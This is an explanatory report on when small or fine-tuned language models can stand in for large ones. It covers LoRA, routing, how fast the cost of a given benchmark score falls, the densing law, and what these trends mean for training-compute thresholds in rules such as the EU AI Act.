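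The scaling laws for loss describe an average over all kinds of text. A general model divides its parameters among many languages, subjects and skills, but a narrow task needs only a few of these. Fine-tuning can direct more of a small model's capacity to the ones the task needs. It also teaches distinctions that are easier to show in examples than to explain in a prompt. A large model fine-tuned on the same examples would usually do at least as well, so the choice depends on whether its remaining lead is worth the higher running cost.

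### Low-rank fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, so a company with 50 tasks ends up with 50 complete models. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) instead stores a small correction for each task. For every table of parameters W, Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the formula

W′ = W + γBA

Training adjusts only the two smaller tables, B and A. W and the scaling factor γ stay fixed. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Their product has the same shape as W, but it can change W's output in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough when the model already has the abilities it needs and only has to apply them differently.

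LoRA also cuts training compute from 6N to about 4N FLOP per token, because the backward pass can skip calculating how the loss depends on W, though it must still do this for each table's input. The memory saving is larger, because full fine-tuning stores extra working values for every parameter and usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model.

After training, a developer can add γBA to W once, so the adapted model takes no more compute to run than the original. Alternatively, a server can keep one copy of W in memory with many corrections, called adapters, and process requests for different tasks in the same batch.

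In Schulman's tests, with ranks from 1 to 512, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to the feed-forward layers as well as attention. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and sometimes when batches were large. Low ranks were enough for reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so 100,000 attempts convey at most 100,000 bits. Even the small adapter in the example could hold that at 2 bits per parameter.

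*LoRA Land* (2024) was an early large test by Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning services. Predibase fine-tuned ten small models on each of 31 tasks, and they beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. GPT-4 was given only a prompt, so the result shows the value of training examples more than the value of small size.

### A classifier in daily use

Airbnb's pricing check provides a more current comparison. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of the company's examples and tested it on 10,000 others. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) with recall (the share of violations the model flags).

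Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. With a prompt of about 400 words, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. Airbnb needs an answer within 200 milliseconds. The small model typically took 35 milliseconds, and GPT-6.1 Sol took about 900.

A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples raised the large models' scores by one to three points, to about the small model's level. The scoring slightly favoured the small model, because Gibson and Elmalaha used the cut-off that gave it the best F1 on the test data, while the large models gave a single verdict. The researchers did not fine-tune a large model. The test examples resembled the training examples, which is reasonable for a product that will keep handling similar content.

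The 1% in the title assumes heavy use. Renting one GPU costs the same whether it is idle or handling thousands of requests a minute, while the large models' owners charge for every request. The two options cost the same at 15 to 30 requests a minute.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling examples and developing the model. Suppose this work costs $100,000, the GPU rents for $1 an hour and the two options break even at 30 requests a minute. At 3,000 requests a minute, the company saves $99 an hour and recovers its investment in six weeks. At 60 requests a minute, it saves $1 an hour and takes 11 years to recover the investment.

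### Choosing the right tools

An AI agent often has to pick a few software tools, such as a flight search or a weather service, from thousands. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to do this. The model splits a request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

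The team first fine-tuned the models on examples written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, and then used reinforcement learning. Training used only the first collection. An answer counted as right only if it contained every necessary tool and no others. The table compares the trained models with Maverick under the best of several prompting methods.

| Tool collection | Maverick, best method | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-1.7B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
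|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 30.6% | 20.5% | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench G2 | 20.8% | 11.2% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla | 16.0% | 8.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT | 47.9% | 53.4% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench | 80.6% | 55.3% | 63.1% | 72.8% |

The small models led on three unfamiliar collections, which is good evidence that they learned more than a list of tools. Maverick won on TaskBench, but its lead over the 8B model is probably only eight tasks, because every score there matches a whole number of tasks out of 103.

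Maverick was a weak baseline, however. It was 18 months old, and the team prompted it without fine-tuning it. It is also a sparse model with about 17 billion active parameters, so it needs only about twice as much compute per token as the 8B model. The scoring may also have favoured the trained models. The answer lists used for training and testing left out tools that Maverick had classed as unnecessary. The small models could learn which tools to leave out from more than 21,000 training requests, while Maverick had only a few examples in its prompt.

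Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, points out that the study gives no figures for inference cost and never ran the chosen tools. The best model chose the whole set of tools correctly less than half the time on the main test, so an agent would still need a way to notice mistakes.

### Tiny networks for puzzles

Some specialised models are hundreds of times smaller than these. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, for puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-1. It has only two layers, which it uses many times. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. In each cycle, the network

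1. updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current notes,
2. updates the draft once, using the new notes.

The model runs 16 rounds of three cycles each. With two tries per puzzle, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, above DeepSeek-R1 (15.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%) but below Grok 4 (66.7%). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

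The model is small but uses a lot of inference compute. Its 16 rounds take 336 passes through the network, or about 4 trillion FLOP for a 30 × 30 grid by the 2N rule. The system also attempts 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example with rotated grids or different colours, and takes the most common answer as its final one. In total, this takes roughly as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write 30,000 tokens. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of the model, which solved 40% of puzzles with this voting step and 29.25% with a single attempt.

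They also found that the model needs an identifier for each puzzle, which it learns during training. With a wrong identifier, its score fell to zero. A developer therefore has to train the model on a new puzzle's solved examples before it can attempt the puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on four H100 chips for about three days, or 288 chip-hours. That is 43 chip-minutes for each of the 400 test puzzles, or about $2 per puzzle at $3 per chip-hour.

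How well a design works also depends on the type of puzzle. A version without attention solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, but none of the mazes in another test. With attention, the model solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that does not need identifiers. The model, also called BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters and infers the rule from the solved examples without further training. In August 2026 it scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per puzzle, also with two tries. By then, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were scoring 97% to 98% at $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

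The cheapest comparable general model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2% for $0.008 after a price cut. BDH-CQ's cost is an estimate based on chip time alone, while Luna's is the price customers pay, so the real difference in running costs is probably smaller than the elevenfold gap between these figures. Small networks are still very cheap to run on these puzzles, but they no longer compete with the best general models on accuracy.

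### Chess

Chess suits specialised models well because a program can generate almost unlimited training data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 270-million-parameter transformer trained on 15.3 billion move ratings from the chess program Stockfish. Without searching ahead, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 1755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

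About 15% of the positions in one test set also appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening moves. Full games soon reach new positions, so memorisation can't explain the model's strength. However, rating the moves for its training data took about 8,900 days of computing time on a single machine.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that does both. They estimate its chess rating at 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 496-point gap between Queen and Gemini means that Queen should score about 95% in games between them. But unlike the general models, Queen contains a separate chess network of 240 million parameters that already plays at a near-superhuman level, and its language model learned to read that network's internal values.

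An ordinary chess program needs far less compute than any of these models. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran a version of Stockfish on a 200 MHz computer from the mid-1990s and estimated its rating at 3300. When a task has fixed rules, the best small specialist may not be a language model.

### General models that caught up

In medicine and finance, general models have overtaken several specialised ones. In 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4, without special training, correctly answered 76% of questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. Models fine-tuned for a single task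 did better than GPT-4 at picking out names in financial documents.

Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) then reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. For each question, Medprompt finds similar solved questions, puts them in the prompt with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders.

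Specialised models can perform worse than the general models they were built from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg et al., 2024) compared medical models with their base models, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. The medical models were clearly better in about 12% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38%. Earlier studies had often used the same prompt for both, which could favour the medical model.

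*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used commercial assistants for doctors.

Several of these specialised systems were large, so the results are only weak evidence about small models. But they show that a new generation of general models, or a better prompt, can remove the benefit of specialised training. Medicine and finance are also much broader than Airbnb's pricing check. Their exams require knowledge of a huge number of facts, and the number of facts a model can store depends on its size.

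### Unfamiliar inputs and lost abilities

A specialised model is most reliable on inputs like those it trained on. The trained 8B tool-selection model scored 41.5% on its own collection but only 25.8% on ToolBench G2, which has eight times as many tools and shares only about 9% of them. The harder test caused some of that drop, since Maverick's best score also fell, from 30.6% to 20.8%.

Engdahl and colleagues changed one feature at a time to see where BDH-CQ fails. In one puzzle, the model had to sort bars by height after seeing solved examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars, but got only 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, adding one solved eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. Covering the full range of expected inputs in the examples can therefore improve accuracy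 a great deal, but it did not eliminate errors here.

One small chess model did well on only part of the task. C1-4B, from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), learned from isolated puzzles and solved about 54% of puzzles on average across 20 themes. It lost all 32 of the full games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new task doesn't use, because training rewards only improvement on the new examples. For example, LLaMA 7B got worse at factual questions after the fine-tuning on broad ChatGPT conversations described earlier. LoRA reduces this damage. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on large amounts of code and mathematics. LoRA usually learned less, but kept more of the models' other abilities. If the LoRA adapter is kept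 separate from the model's weights, removing it also restores the original model exactly.

Another way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier is to mix old material into the new training, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they taught Queen progressively harder questions about chess positions. A model that will only ever screen text for rule violations can get worse at writing poems without harm, but the loss matters when the task grows or an unusual case calls for general knowledge. For tasks that change from week to week, Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model with a good prompt.

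### Sending hard cases to a larger model

*Routing* lets a system use a small model for most requests and a large one for the rest. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes two versions. In one, a small judge model chooses a suitable model for each call. In the other, every task starts on a cheap model and moves to a larger one after repeated bad turns.

The savings depend on how well the router detects the small model's mistakes. Suppose the small model costs 5% as much as the large one and answers 80% of requests correctly. The large model answers all of those correctly and three-quarters of the rest, for a total of 95%. The small model tries every request first, and the router needlessly sends the large model a tenth of the requests that the small model answered correctly.

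| Small model's wrong answers passed on | Final accuracy | Cost relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 33% |
| 75% | 91% | 28% |
| 50% | 88% | 23% |
| 25% | 84% | 18% |

A router that misses the small model's mistakes looks cheaper because it escalates to the larger model less often. Some mistakes are easy to spot, such as a missing answer or code that doesn't run, but others look like normal answers. In one task in Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), Qwen 3.7 Plus failed mostly by writing too little, which software can detect, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 failed mostly by choosing the wrong category.

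A model's stated confidence may not be a reliable sign that it is right. In *A 4B model caught every bad answer*, Churchill (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to reject bad answers before a more expensive check. On a small set of examples, the model caught all the bad answers but also rejected half the good ones, with a stated confidence of at least 95%. Qwen3.5-9B was similarly overconfident in the terminal tests described earlier.

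*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) reports a more successful test on a set of banking tasks. Models can fail in different ways with the same prompt, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One of the three set-ups also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on tasks that were not used to tune the instructions, which guards against instructions that work only on familiar cases.

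The 7% figure leaves out the developer's time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark does this automatically, but a bank might have to pay staff to review conversations. Part of the method was better prompting, so a fair comparison would also give the large model instructions adapted to its own failures.

Splitting a single job between two models can also reduce quality. Splunk's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing* describes Minions, a 2025 Stanford study in which a small model on the user's device discussed long documents with a large model in the cloud. The cost of using the large model fell by a factor of 30, but the pair kept only 87% of the large model's quality. The small model had trouble following multi-step instructions over a long text.

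### Are small models enough for most agent work?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper linked to Nvidia, argues that AI agents should use small models for most of their work. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

The paper argues that most of an agent's calls to a language model are repetitive requests, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program, which need a strict format and little general knowledge. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. The agent's calls can also serve as training data. A developer can log them, remove private information, group similar requests and fine-tune a small model for each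 group, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

One objection the paper addresses is that, under the scaling laws, a large model should beat a small one of the same generation on any language task. The paper argues that small models can be fine-tuned, given more inference compute, or built with designs suited to their size. Fine-tuning is the strongest of these arguments, as the Airbnb result shows, but developers can often fine-tune the large model too. Extra inference compute helps less when wrong answers are hard to detect.

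Many of the paper's examples also compare small models with older large ones. According to the paper, for example, SmolLM2, a family of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Such comparisons show how quickly small models improve, but a developer choosing a model today can also use a newer large one.

Another objection is that large providers can keep their chips busy, while a company running its own small model may leave its own idle and still has to pay staff to maintain the model. The paper accepts that the question is open. At Airbnb, a dedicated GPU was worthwhile only above 15 to 30 requests a minute, and many steps in a company's agent may never receive that many. LoRA weakens the objection, because dozens of rarely used adapters can share one busy server.

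Small errors add up over a long task, so a model that is slightly less accurate at each step can complete far fewer tasks if nothing catches its mistakes. The percentage saved may also be smaller than the percentage of calls moved to small models. If those calls make up 80% of the total but only 40% of the bill, moving them can save at most 40%.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, but large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and combining information from long texts. The position paper likewise accepts a mixture of models where an agent needs general reasoning or open-ended conversation. The best model size can differ even between steps that look similar. Fronset found that Claude Haiku 5.5 did as well as the larger Opus 5.5 at matching items to categories, but at choosing authoritative sources GLM-5.3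 scored 8.65 out of 10 and its smaller Flash version 8.11. A developer who has logged an agent's calls can change the model for one step at a time and measure how many whole tasks still succeed.

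## How fast a given level of performance becomes cheaper

Comparisons between small and large models go out of date quickly because new models keep matching the scores of older ones at much lower prices, and some are also much smaller. The useful numbers for a forecaster are how fast the price of a given score falls and how much of that fall comes from smaller models.

### The price of a benchmark score

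Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. Their research group, Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of maths, science and games of skill at different dates over the past three years. The search covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it compares small models that reason for a long time with large ones that answer at once.

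In their main example, reaching 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. They call the first model o3, but the date and score fit o3-mini. Epoch AI's own data list o3 as released in April 2025 with a score of 83%. The starting point was therefore probably already one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

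| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Maths | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows matter most for forecasts. If the 75-fold rate held for two years, prices would fall more than 5,000-fold, but if the rate slowed steadily between those two values, they would fall about 350-fold. Prices also fall unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the hard maths test FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

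The result also depends heavily on which scores one tracks. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised this to 32,000-fold. With that weighting, leaving out a single score level lowered it to 27-fold.

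Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined list prices with test results for about 500 models and estimated that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. This is an average over all the models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest. It also leaves out any change in how many tokens a task takes. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

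Almost all of the decline came from new models, including several small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. The list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, so a buyer gets the 13-fold rate only by repeatedly switching to the cheapest adequate model.

### Where the savings come from

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and included only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices fell faster among all models than among open ones, and the team therefore attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. They divided the decline among open models by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

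| Yearly fall in price, as a factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style maths |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to lower margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the last three factors gives the first row. The split is rough, because the 90% interval for all models on maths runs from 5 to 26. The hardware share may also be larger now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have evidently also improved in memory and communication, which the usual hardware figures leave out. Prices can also fall because companies accept losses, so they may not reflect costs accurately.

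"Better algorithms" covers smaller models, better training data, distillation and sparse designs. Nobody can separate their effects properly while most developers keep parameter counts secret. Ruiloba Portilla found that, among models with known sizes, the ratio of actual size to the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute falls by about 42% a year. Models can still grow in absolute terms. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the optimal size doubles and the actual size grows by 16%.

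The contribution of small models also depends on the task. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Lightweight models drove the savings on basic arithmetic, large models on questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models on hard maths.

### How fast the necessary size shrinks

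Xiao and colleagues looked at size directly in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's *capability density* as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

The numerator of a model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, estimated from a scaling law fitted to a series of reference models. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

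The *densing law* is the finding that the density of the best models grows exponentially. Bojie Li gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for reasoning tests, which means the model size needed for a given score shrinks almost 11-fold a year. At that rate, a score that takes 70 billion parameters today would take 6.5 billion in a year and 600 million in two.

Longer training can't explain this by itself. Even with unlimited text, it can only cut a model to about 15% of the compute-optimal size, and under the densing law models shrink by more than that in under ten months. The rest would have to come from better data, distillation, reasoning training or a closer fit to the tests. The trend also can't continue for long. After four years, the 70-billion-parameter model would have shrunk to about 5 million parameters, which could store little more than a megabyte of facts.

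### Frontier performance on one graphics card

Epoch AI also found that models that can run on a single gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, matched the best models' scores after 6 to 12 months. The card cost under $2,500. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, half the card's memory.

For example, a 31-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 released in July 2025 scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 60% for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months earlier. Qwen3 was also slightly ahead on LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. These data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since.

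### Do the gains hold outside the tests?

Both the densing law and the graphics-card lag depend on the tests one chooses. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model from December 2024, scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the best model from six months earlier, but on LMArena it was still behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its lag was about six months on GPQA Diamond and more than 18 months on LMArena.

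Factual recall departs most from the densing law. If the law applied to Bojie Li's factual questions, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times their actual gain. A forecaster can use the densing law for skills such as school maths, but not for knowledge.

Training aimed at the tests is harder to detect. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Xiao and colleagues say researchers must keep replacing the tests used to measure density, because models soon do well on existing ones.

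Six of the ten tests that link older and newer models in Zhu's ability scale behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that test questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu left these six out, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline slowed from 40% to 29% a year. In a version that treats the ability estimates as exact, it slowed from 59% to 32%. Only the second change is too large to be due to chance.

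There is less evidence from ordinary work. French-Owen (2026), in *Small Models Have Arrived*, had models research a person's interests and build a website with news for that person. This cost about $1 with mid-priced models of the previous generation and about 10 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose results were "pretty decent". That is one engineer's informal judgement, but nobody had trained the model for that test. For harder work, there may be no price to track yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

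### Two recent pairs

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a drop of that size would take about nine months, but Astra was only a few months old. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score.

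The lower cost does not show that Sol has 15% as many parameters. A model priced at 30% as much per token that used half as many tokens would also cost 15% as much. The lower price per token could come from fewer active parameters, better use of the chips or a smaller margin, and OpenAI does not publish the size of either model.

The models in the other pair don't perform equally well. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo solved 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% but cost ten times as much. Per solved task, Ergo cost about 13% as much as Opus. If tests could catch every failure, a developer could try Ergo first and send the remaining 35% of tasks to Opus, for about 45% of the cost of using Opus alone. Without such tests, the developer has to weigh Ergo's savings against more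 than twice as many failures. Amazon released Ergo's parameters, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 5.5, so the ratio of their sizes is unknown.

### More compute for the same task, or a larger task

The price of a fixed score is falling, but the best models cost more and more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Whether progress will soon become too expensive to continue, as some forecasters conclude, depends on what the extra money buys. This invented example shows how.

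| | Cost of a person doing the task | Cost of the model | Model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one-hour task | $50 | $1 | 2% |
| New model, eight-hour task | $400 | $8 | 2% |
| New model, one-hour task, much more reasoning | $50 | $8 | 16% |

The new model's bill is eight times the old one's in both cases. On the eight-hour task, the bill is higher because the model does more work, as a person would, so another such eightfold increase would not make it less competitive. On the one-hour task, the model uses eight times as much compute to succeed where the old one might have failed, and another eightfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

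A forecaster who counts both as inference scaling will predict a limit too early if models are mostly taking on larger tasks, but one who counts neither will miss that some gains came from spending more and can't be repeated many times. Falling prices can also leave room to raise spending again. If the price of the new performance falls 13-fold in a year, the 16% becomes about 1%.

The questions on a fixed test don't get longer, so rising costs mean larger models or more reasoning per question. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when cost was held constant. Cost mattered much less on maths and software tests.

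### What this means for training-compute thresholds

Some rules depend on a model's training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times that threshold.

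Each of the substitutes for size makes that number a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A 32-billion-parameter model doesn't reach 10²⁵ FLOP until it has trained on about 52 trillion tokens. Models of that size were matching the best scores of 6 to 12 months earlier, so capabilities that first appear above the threshold can soon appear in models that fall below it and run on a personal computer. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on some tests a model without reasoning would need ten times as much training compute to match one with it, so on those tests a threshold that was right for older models would be ten times too high for reasoning models.

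The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that a developer could give a model a lot of inference compute, train a new model of similar size on the resulting answers, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that companies are doing this in a self-sustaining loop, but notes that cheap inference makes it easier. The AI Act's recitals count compute for generating synthetic training data towards a model's training total, which closes part of the regulatory gap, although regulators would have to rely on developers to report that compute.

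Ruiloba Portilla still argues for keeping thresholds. The gains from extra reasoning level off, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget examined. The measured exchange rates also cover only about a tenfold difference in training compute, so they give little reason to think that a 10²⁴ FLOP model could match a 10²⁷ FLOP one by reasoning longer. The advantage of training is often largest on hard tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming. MIRI's governance team, which hosted the analysis, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but these findings don't depend on that proposal.

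Compute thresholds are also practical because a developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, while tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model and can miss things. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to choose the few models to examine first, where new capabilities are most likely to appear, but they can't assume that every model below it is safe. The AI Act allows for this by letting the European Commission also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP and change the threshold as technology improves.
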